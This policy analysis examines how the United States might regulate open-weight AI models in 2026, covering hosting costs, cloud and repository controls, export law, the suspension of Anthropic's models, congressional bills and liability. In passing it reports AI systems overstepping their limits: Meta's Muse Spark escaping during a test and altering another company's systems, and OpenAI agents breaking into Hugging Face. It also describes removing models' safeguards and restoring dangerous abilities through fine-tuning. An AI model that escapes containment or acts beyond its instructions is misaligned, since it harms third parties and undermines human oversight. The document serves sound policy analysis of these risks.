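The entries for Meta and Mistral come from Özcan and colleagues and describe the position in July 2025. Meta did not commit in its framework to publishing its assessments, so outsiders could not check whether it had followed its own rules. By August 2025, Meta had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth. Özcan and colleagues wrote too early to cover Amazon's Ergo.

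Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A high score shows that the model is strong at hacking, which attracts customers as well as warning regulators. It doesn't show how much more an attacker could get the model to do. The Next Web reports that when SaferAI, an outside safety group, gave the earlier GLM-5.2 a set of risky hacking and biology tasks, the model refused none of them.

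Moonshot's comparison is more useful for a release decision. The version that kept the hacking material suggests that a downloader might restore roughly 10 percentage points on the company's test by training K3.1 Pro on similar data. But Moonshot did not report trying to restore the ability in the released model, and a determined attacker who trained it specifically for hacking might exceed the score of the version that kept the material.

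Özcan and colleagues warned that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Tse and colleagues now say that worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning is necessary before any open release of a leading model. Z.ai helped write that recommendation after publishing GLM-5.3, so its next model will be the first test of whether the company follows it.

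## Controls on hosting, running and using released models

After a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can recall the copies. Critics of release rules base their third premise on this, and nobody seriously disputes it. But a weights file is useless until someone loads it onto a machine with enough memory, and most people depend on a company for the download, the machine or both. Governments can regulate those companies and forbid businesses to use a particular model. Such controls can affect how many people run the model and what it costs them, but they can't reduce the most that open-weight models can do, because somebody will still be able to run the model.

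### How much memory a model needs

The memory a computer needs to hold a model's weights is

memory in gigabytes (GB) = weights in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with a trillion weights needs 1,000 GB of memory to hold them at 8 bits each, or 500 GB at 4 bits. A common type of data-centre processor has 80 GB, so holding the weights takes at least 13 processors at 8 bits or 7 at 4 bits. The model also needs working memory for each conversation, which grows with the length of the text. Notebookcheck gives the minimum for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, as 16 Nvidia H20 or H200 processors. Sixteen H20s have about 1,500 GB in total, 1.5 times what the weights need at 8 bits.

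People often fit a model onto a smaller machine by rounding its weights to fewer bits. This saves less memory with Kimi K3 because Moonshot already trained it to work with 4-bit weights, according to Nvidia's page on the model. Halving the memory it needs would mean storing most weights in 2 bits, which usually makes a model's answers noticeably worse.

| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could hold them |
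|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, small distilled version | 14 billion | 4 | 7 GB | A graphics card with 12 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1, larger distilled version | 32 billion | 4 | 16 GB | A personal computer with extra memory |
| A trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 7 processors with 80 GB each |
| A trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 processors with 80 GB each |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Mostly 4 | 1,560 GB | 20 processors with 80 GB each |

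Controls on data centres do not affect people who run one of the small models at home. Those models are weaker, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that they match the leading models within a year. If that still holds, home users will have a model about as capable as K3 by the middle of 2027. A small model can match a large one on a benchmark and still do worse on a long attack, so the hardware barrier may last longer for the most dangerous uses.

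A patient user can also run a large model on cheaper equipment. At 4 bits per weight, K3 uses 52 GB of weights for each token. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB a second, so a computer fetching the weights from one would take more than seven seconds per token, or 86 days for a million tokens. A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory, read at perhaps 400 GB a second, could write a million tokens in about 36 hours. That might be fast enough for an attacker with a single target, though it is far too slow for a company with thousands of customers.

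### Buying a machine or renting one

快刀青衣 estimates that K3's recommended hardware costs 17 million yuan, which most businesses cannot afford. He expects a small or medium-sized company to spend between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of yuan a month on Moonshot's API instead. Even at 50,000 yuan a month, 17 million yuan would cover 28 years of API use. Nearly everyone who uses a model of this size will therefore run it on someone else's machines.

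Renting the machines is much cheaper than buying them. Two servers with eight H200 processors each have enough memory for K3's weights, and at $3 per processor per hour they would cost about $1,150 a day. A criminal gang hoping for a large ransom could afford that for a week, though most teenagers could not. Through a hosted service, an attacker pays only for tokens, and in the UK study a full-length simulated attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. If every hosted service refused to serve an attacker, their costs might rise from a few dollars to a thousand or more. This would put off casual users but do much less to stop organised criminals.

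### What cloud companies can check

Some cloud companies run a released model themselves and sell its answers. 张 lists Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean among the platforms that supported K3 on the day Moonshot released it. Such a host receives every request, so it can filter dangerous ones, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts, as the developer of a closed model can. It also chooses which models to offer, so a government could order it to drop a particular model.

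Other cloud companies rent out processors and leave the customer to install the software. They know who pays, where the customer connects from and how many processors are in use, but they don't normally see which model is running. They could inspect customers' files, but hospitals and law firms rent private machines partly to prevent that. Identity checks are more practical. They make it harder to rent anonymously and leave a record for the police. The Biden administration proposed reporting rules for cloud companies, but the rules never took effect.

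Identity checks fail when a customer uses a shell company, a stolen identity or a reseller. Resellers got large numbers of fraudulent accounts past Anthropic's checks. A cloud company that only rents out processors has less information for spotting such customers, because it can't read the requests sent to the models they run.

The rules also don't apply outside the country. Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam, and Moonshot sells K3 from Beijing. Huawei announced on release day that K3 would run on its Ascend processors, so a host could offer the model without American chips. And the list includes vLLM, a free program for running models rather than a host. Anyone can install it on a private server, where no supplier checks the user's identity or watches for abuse.

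Truth on the Market's *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* still favours focusing effort on cloud services, APIs, identity systems and monitoring, and compares the task to preventing fraud. The comparison suits ordinary cybercrime, since a bank that stops most fraud can absorb the remaining losses. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, where a single user who gets past the checks could cause a catastrophe.

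### What a repository can remove

Hugging Face can delete a model, require users to log in before they download it, or limit access to people the developer approves. After a deletion, anyone with a copy can still post it on another site or pass it on through a file-sharing network.

K3's file size slows copying a little. On a home connection of 100 megabits a second, K3 would take about 35 hours to download, compared with nine minutes for the 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. Few people will host a public copy of K3 for free, but a criminal group needs to download it only once.

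Altered copies are harder to detect. A repository can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing one weight changes the hash. The repository could instead compare the weights themselves, because a lightly fine-tuned model stays close to the original. This would take more computing and would work only on files that the repository holds. The July letter on open weights, posted by Microsoft (2026), concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace.

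A government could go further and require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. Just Security objects that such checks, which export controls on open models would require, would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse. The checks would also fail as soon as one approved person shared the file, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

### MacCarthy's case for driving dangerous models underground

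Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks these imperfect controls are good enough to support a ban on models that fail government tests. He opposes a general ban on open models but sees no reason to exempt them from the tests closed models would face. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy argues that this is no reason to test it less.

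One of two objections MacCarthy expects is that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. He describes how Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weak because the developer of a closed model decides whether to offer fine-tuning and can inspect the data customers use for it. A better answer would be to have examiners remove the model's refusals before testing it.

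The other objection is that nobody could enforce the ban. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while criminals abroad would download the model. MacCarthy answers that people need somewhere to get the weights and somewhere to run them, and that American law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The model would still exist, but using it would be like buying stolen credit cards on the dark web, which most people and nearly all companies avoid.

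He compares the ban to laws against guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images. Guns are a poor comparison because nobody can copy one over the internet. Copyright infringement is a closer comparison, and it remains common. Companies do far more to remove abuse images, but no lawful business wants those. Many businesses want a cheap and capable model and would lobby to keep it.

MacCarthy's argument is most convincing for very large models. Few people could download K3 in a day, and fewer could run it without renting a machine, although Peng says that published weights spread around the world in minutes. If American hosts stopped offering K3, many casual users would probably stop using it. The ban would achieve much less against a model that runs on a home computer. If small models match K3 within a year or so, the benefit of outlawing K3 would shrink over about the same period.

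How much harm the ban prevented would depend on who causes the harm. Suppose opportunists cause a share q of it and skilled criminals cause the rest. If the ban stopped a share a of the opportunists' harm and a share s of the skilled criminals', it would reduce the total by

q × a + (1 − q) × s

Suppose the ban stops 80 per cent of the harm that opportunists do but only 10 per cent of the harm that skilled criminals do. If opportunists cause four-fifths of all harm, the total falls by 66 per cent. If they cause one-fifth, it falls by 24 per cent. Critics are right that the ban would hinder skilled criminals least, but it could still be worthwhile if opportunists caused most of the harm. That seems more likely for fraud and simple hacking than for attacks on power grids.

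Lawful users would lose most, including some who defend systems against attacks. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, GLM-5.2 helped it work through a log of more than 17,000 actions in hours instead of days. The company ran the model on its own hardware, so it didn't have to send sensitive data to anyone else. An American ban based on refusal tests might have made GLM-5.2 illegal before Hugging Face needed it, because the model refused none of SaferAI's risky tasks.

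MacCarthy accepts that the main gap is hosts and customers outside American jurisdiction. He wants the United States to negotiate with China over dangerous models and to make passing the tests a condition of selling in the American market.

### Proposals to ban Chinese models

MacCarthy's ban would apply to any model that failed a test, including an American one. In July 2026, Trump administration officials were considering restricting models for being Chinese. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), they had discussed four measures the year before. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four, but some of those colleagues had since left, and the success of Kimi K3 revived the idea.

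| Measure | Likely effect on reach | Likely effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List | Large companies might avoid the models, but the files would stay available | Lawyers' fees and licence applications |
| Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Small hosts would probably drop the models, while private copies would be unaffected | Higher prices from the hosts that remain |
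| Publish a security warning | Cautious businesses would stop using the models | Little direct cost |
| Use powers over domestic supply chains | Depends on which products and buyers the rules cover | Suppliers would have to check and replace models |

An Entity List designation doesn't seem to cut off American access to a laboratory's models, although one of Axios' sources expected it to. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the list, but Hugging Face still used its GLM-5.2 in July, and anyone could download GLM-5.3 in September. This fits Stout's point that a listing doesn't cover public downloads.

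Financial sanctions on Moonshot could have more effect because of K3's licence. Sharma notes that it requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Thunder Compute, a cloud company, puts the threshold at $20 million in annual revenue. If sanctions barred American companies from dealing with Moonshot, the largest American hosts could probably no longer offer K3 lawfully. Smaller hosts and companies that ran K3 only for their own staff wouldn't need an agreement.

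An outright ban on use would be harder to enforce. Businesses can run the models on private infrastructure (Tom's Hardware, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*), and an inspector can't see from outside which model a company has installed. Most large companies would probably obey anyway, because they have auditors, insurers and employees who might report them, so a ban is likely to work best on the users who were least likely to commit crimes.

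This is why Dario Amodei objects to banning Chinese models in American businesses. In Anthropic's July statement, he adds that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Anthropic is one of the companies that would gain, which makes his objection more credible. The objection is hard to answer when it comes to deliberate misuse, because a ransomware gang could still use K3 even if a hospital had to stop using it to summarise letters.

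The objection doesn't cover harm to the businesses themselves. A model might write insecure code, or behave badly in rare situations that ordinary tests miss. A company might also come to depend on a supplier that later raises its prices. A ban on use would reduce those risks, though a government would need to show that they are worse with Chinese models than with others. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares such a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which led to higher prices.

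A ban would also reduce what Moonshot earns from American customers, which might slow its next model. The company's API revenue has reportedly tripled since it released K3, according to Sharma. But Moonshot earns nothing from American users who run their own copies, and it could still sell to the rest of the world.

The administration had not imposed a ban by the autumn. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration's August framework for testing new models expressly leaves open models unrestricted after release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not put any laboratory on the Entity List over the distillation allegations. In July, one of Axios' sources had predicted that pressure would come more slowly, through purchasing rules, threats of listing and public criticism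 of companies that use Chinese models.

### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies were using the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

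The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) examines whether companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The chairs make 12 recommendations. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but not from American business in general. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically and support an American open-weight alternative.

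A rule on federal contracts is easier to enforce than a general ban because the government is the customer. It can ask what a product contains, audit the answer and refuse to pay. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted so far works through government purchasing. An annual defence bill, for example, required the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. But a contractor may not know which model is inside the software it buys. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

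The chairs therefore recommend an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the models in a product. If each supplier had to name the model it started from, a contractor could trace a renamed copy of Qwen back to Alibaba. The list would depend on honest suppliers, because a model's origin can't be reliably identified from its weights. Contractors could also face higher costs, because the leading closed American models cost far more than Chinese open ones and the best American open-weight model is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

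The chairs justify acting early by comparing Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs think models could be worse, because they are harder to find than a radio on a mast and can take months to replace. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, thinks the comparison is wrong for the weights themselves, because a buyer can keep a downloaded model for ever, and a government ministry that uses a Chinese model today could switch to an American one within months. She sees more danger in the chips, cloud services and trained staff that build up around a family of models, and in users' need for the next release.

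If switching really takes only months, companies could replace the barred models fairly easily, which weakens the case for urgency but also means the ban would burden them less. Switching would be harder for a company that has fine-tuned a Chinese model on years of its own data. It would still have the data, but it would have to repeat the fine-tuning on another model and test the result.

The chairs also warn of attacks, citing a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that open models already help criminals, but a ban covering federal contractors would not have stopped the attacker. A hosting company might have, if the attacker had used DeepSeek through its service and the company had been monitoring for abuse. If the attacker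 ran a private copy, only the banks' own defences could have stopped the attack.

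## Open weights in United States law and policy

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Officials have considered restrictions several times since 2024, but each time they left published weights unrestricted or restricted closed models instead. Three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models made by developers within its jurisdiction. Courts might object to a rule that requires people to get the government's permission before publishing a file.

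### The 2024 report and the 2025 export rule

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study the risks and benefits of open weights. In its July 2024 report, the agency judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, though it did not rule them out for later models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to act.

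Six months later, the Commerce Department put model weights on its export control list for the first time. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded published weights, so a developer that might have needed a licence to send its weights to one company abroad could have published them without one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that this exclusion left most open development outside the controls.

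Excluding open-weight models made sense for those already public, since a licence requirement could not have recovered the copies. It was harder to defend for future models, because a developer could avoid the control by publishing the weights. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open one, so publishing a model trained with well over 10²⁶ operations would have allowed less powerful closed models to be exported without a licence too.

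The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access to chips. Until then, the entry for closed weights stayed on the list, but the government did not enforce it. When officials wanted to restrict two closed models in June 2026, they used a different part of the export rules.

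### The order that switched off two closed models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the requirement as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

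Anthropic could not have obeyed the letter by blocking only foreign customers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that customers register with an email address and are not asked their nationality. A customer abroad can appear to be in Ohio by using a virtual private network, which hides where a connection comes from. Even accurate location data would not have shown that an engineer in San Francisco was foreign. An American could also lawfully ask the model a question and forward the answer overseas.

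The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Although the rule was about foreigners, it had left American customers without the models for eighteen days.

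The letter used a procedure that lets the department tell one company, without warning or public comment, that it now needs a licence. Officials had used the procedure before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a section about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign national. The letter also didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models had.

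### What counts as an export

Export law covers physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to make or use a controlled item. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The government could try to apply these rules to a model's weights, to its answers, or to any use of the model.

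Model weights fit the category of technology best. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", because whoever has them can run the model. But customers of a hosted service never receive the weights, so a control on weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers best able to fix the safeguards.

The case for controlling the models' answers is less certain. Working code for a cyberattack might count as information needed to use a controlled item. That could support a limit on certain answers, but the letter named the two models without specifying any kind of answer. To justify blocking every use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones.

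The theory that all access counts as an export is the weakest of these theories. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

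The government might reply that access to a model gives away the technology because customers can distil the model by asking it enough questions. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing hosted models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule leaves out finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to something like its source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't turn a hosted model into controlled technology. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a hosted model is not an export.

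### Why no such letter could recall open weights

The June letter worked because Anthropic ran every copy of both models. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights a week earlier, the same letter could have closed the company's own service, but everyone who had downloaded the model, including foreigners, could have kept using it without needing anything more from Anthropic.

Section 734.7 of the export regulations excludes most software and technology once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions. Export law fits weights more easily than any other part of an AI model, but this exclusion lets a developer take them outside that law by posting them.

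The Commerce Department has already made exceptions to this exemption. Some published encryption software stays under the regulations unless the publisher meets certain conditions. Files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun also stay under the regulations, even if they are on a public website. The department could try to write a similar exception for weights above some level of danger. This would give it legal authority over American developers and repositories, but the 3D-gun rule has not removed those files from the internet.

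A letter sent before publication would be more useful. Meta said in the summer that it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. If the government had thought the model too dangerous, it could have told Meta to get a licence before uploading them. Meta might have answered that posting the weights for everyone was publication, which the regulations exempt, and a court would have had to decide. The same letter to Moonshot would have had little force, because its weights start out in China and Moonshot does not need to export them from the United States.

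In the summer of 2026, the government shut down two closed models over a disputed way around their safeguards, while Americans could freely download Chinese open-weight models whose safeguards anyone could remove. The closed models were more capable, which is a reason to worry about them more. But the government also treated the two differently partly because it had someone it could order to switch the closed models off.

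### The voluntary federal review

President Trump signed an order in early June 2026 setting up voluntary reviews by federal agencies of new frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The administration published little about how the reviews would work. MacCarthy considers them voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses knows the government may use export controls against it, as it had against Anthropic.

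The review reportedly excludes open-weight models, including American ones from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese models. MacCarthy thinks the exclusion goes too far and wants open models to face the same tests as closed ones.

The exclusion has a practical defence. American agencies can't make a laboratory in Beijing hand over an unreleased model, but they can download a published one and test it without anyone's cooperation, as CAISI did with several Chinese models. The government therefore loses little from the exclusion where Chinese developers are concerned. It loses more with American developers, because a review of Muse Spark before publication could lead Meta to change the model, while a later review could only warn people about it.

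Leaving open models out could also lead some undecided companies to publish their weights, if doing so spares them months of questions from federal agencies. The effect is probably small for a company that makes its money by selling access, because it would lose far more by giving away the weights than by going through a review.

In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline goes further than the June order, but it is still weaker than a statute, and a later administration could drop it.

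### Three bills in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would put federal oversight into law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | What happens before release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | The developer needs approval | Independent verification organisations |
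| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | The model must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Tests, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

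MONITOR is closest to the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. A licence makes the developer wait for the regulator's approval, so an overworked regulator would delay releases under MONITOR. Under a weaker bill that only gave the regulator a power to block, developers could go ahead unless it objected, and an overworked regulator would miss dangerous releases.

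The SAFE AI draft would apply earlier than the other two bills, with evaluators testing a model before the company used it internally as well as before its public release. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The power to set these limits is the one in the three bills most likely to affect how capable open models can become, because it could hold back the American closed models that other developers learn from. It would have that effect only if foreign developers could not reach the same level by themselves.

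Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. METR found that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will double five times in those 18 months, making it 32 times as long. Open models only a few months behind would have made most of that gain too.

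One criticism of FRONTIER is that testers would have no binding standards. Two testing organisations could see the same score on a hacking test and disagree about whether the model was safe. A developer might then choose the more lenient organisation, unless the regulator assigned the testers.

The SAFE outline also includes civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs argues that companies currently write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy emphasises outside checks and leaving room for states such as Utah. She is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills, and one Republican will not be enough to pass a bill that the White House opposes.

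### Whether posting weights is a release

A bill that requires approval before release has to apply when a developer posts the weights. It could use the definition in California's frontier law, where deploying a model means making it available to someone else to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. This definition covers posting weights, which lets others do all four.

Whether posting the weights requires separate approval matters just as much. If a single approval under MONITOR covered both a hosted service and the weights, a developer could pass because the service's filters worked and then publish the weights without those filters. A bill could prevent this by treating the upload as a new release.

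The same problem could arise under SAFE, even though its tests start before internal use. A model that is safe enough for a company's engineers to use on its own machines may not be safe enough to release for anyone to download. Evaluators inside the company could at least test for the worst case by retraining the model before anyone outside has the weights.

The power to block in all three bills would be far more effective against open models if the regulator used it before the developer uploaded the weights, because a later order would leave private copies running.

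Foreign developers are a gap in these measures. The July version of FRONTIER defined a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started training, a frontier model. A Chinese company that sells to Americans could meet that definition. Whether it complied would depend on how much it wanted American customers, and a company that only posts model weights for download has few American sales to lose.

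### Who answers for a modified model

Suppose Meta publishes a model, a start-up fine-tunes it to run errands online, and a customer's copy breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to. The injured company could blame Meta, the start-up or the customer. Responsibility is easier to assign with a closed model, because the developer usually runs the system that did the damage.

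The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision seems aimed at agents that go beyond their instructions, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It applies less clearly when a criminal tells a model to attack someone, because the criminal intended the attack. For a modified open model, liability would also depend on who counts as the developer.

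The July version of FRONTIER was meant to cover modified models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and any later substantial modification. A model already above the threshold would therefore still be a frontier model after someone substantially modified it. It is less clear whether that person would also have "trained" it and so become a frontier developer. Most people who fine-tune models would avoid the heavier duties anyway, because those depended on how much a company and its affiliates had spent on AI development over 36 months.

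According to the best available estimate, Kimi K3 was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so that version would not have covered it. K3.1 Pro, which had extra training, would have been closer to the threshold.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a more precise threshold for who was responsible for a modified model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have been responsible for the result. Below that threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause a catastrophe. O'Brien and colleagues spent about $100 to restore some of the dangerous biology knowledge they had filtered out of a small model. Under SB 1047, a similar change to a covered model would have left the original developer responsible, even though the developer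 could not see or stop it.

A developer can't prevent others from modifying a model after releasing its weights, but it can predict that someone will try. This is the best argument for giving the developer some responsibility for harmful modifications. It chose to publish the weights, and it could have first tested what a hostile user might do with $100 or $10,000. The argument gets weaker as the modification gets more expensive, because a group that spends millions on retraining creates much of the danger itself.

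Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that many safety bills assume one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. SB 1047 had this problem at first because it required developers to be able to shut a model down. Legislators then limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. Slater says that in more recent California debates, open-source developers found similar problems and got legislators to change the bills while keeping the bills' safety aims. That took legal and technical expertise, which volunteer projects often can't afford.

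### A safe harbour for open developers

A safe harbour would make the legal position of open developers clearer. A developer that met certain conditions before publishing a model would not be liable for what other people did with modified copies. The conditions might include testing the model after hostile fine-tuning, filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, publishing the results, and staying below a limit on dangerous capabilities. A developer that did not meet them would face ordinary lawsuits.

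American copyright law protects websites that host other people's uploads through a safe harbour, on the condition that they take down infringing files when the copyright owner complains. A takedown condition would do little in a safe harbour for open-weight developers, because a developer can take down its original posting but not the copies. The conditions would have to apply before publication.

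A safe harbour can give a developer a stronger reason to take precautions than liability alone. Suppose publishing a model carries a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 million in harm, for which the developer would pay. Its expected liability is $2 million. If testing and filtering cost $800,000 and halve the risk, they cut that expected liability by $1 million under ordinary rules. With a safe harbour they cut it by the full $2 million, because the developer no longer pays for the harm that remains.

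The safe harbour also removes a developer's reason to do more than its conditions require. If spending another $200,000 would halve the remaining risk again, preventing $500,000 of expected harm, a liable developer would spend it, but one already in the safe harbour would not. The regulator would need to tighten the conditions as methods improved, or developers would leave cheap precautions unused.

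A safe harbour would also make it harder for victims to recover their losses. A hospital attacked with a modified model could still sue the attacker, who may be abroad and have no money. Congress could require developers who use the safe harbour to pay into a compensation fund, though this might be too expensive for a university or a small company. Without a safe harbour, those developers might stop publishing because they couldn't get insurance, while a company the size of Meta could afford the legal costs and continue.

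### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. None creates a general licensing requirement for publishing weights. The California law, SB 53, requires large developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

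Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced this approach to the dispute over SB 1047, after which state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability. This suits open developers, who can publish a safety report as easily as anyone else. Reporting incidents is harder for them because their models run on private machines, so they will probably learn about an attack from news reports, whereas a company that hosts its own model may notice a customer planning one.

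These laws apply to open and closed models alike, but they do not cover most of the leading open ones. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its fuller duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kimi K3 is probably too small to be covered, but a future open model from Meta or Amazon could be if its training used enough computing power. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California applies the law will matter well beyond the state.

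The definitions can also subtly favour closed or open developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page federal draft from June 2026. The state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident would cause the deaths or damage, a condition the federal draft dropped. If thousands of criminals each did modest damage with copies of one open model, the total could count as a catastrophe under the federal definition but not under the state ones.

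The draft also exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas the state laws put some duties on smaller companies. Revenue is a poor guide to the danger of an open model, because a well-funded start-up could spend heavily on training, give the weights away and earn almost nothing.

Congress might have replaced the state laws altogether. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned its frontier provisions into the first FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praised them for moving from draft to bill in seven weeks. That version also limited state law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft in September would have limited state law too, while combining a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power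 to block unsafe models. By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws.

A state could therefore go further and require approval before anyone publishes weights. A developer might publish from another state instead, though a state such as California could still apply its rule to models offered to its residents. Fifty different approval systems would burden open developers most, because they can't keep a public file out of one state the way a hosted service can turn away customers there.

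### The exemption for informational materials

The president can also restrict a foreign company through sanctions, which block dealings with it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In 1988 Congress exempted informational materials such as books, films and recordings through the Berman Amendment, and in 1994 it extended the exemption to such materials in any format. The Treasury generally applies the exemption to works that already exist, so an American may import a finished book from a sanctioned country but may not always pay its author to write a new one.

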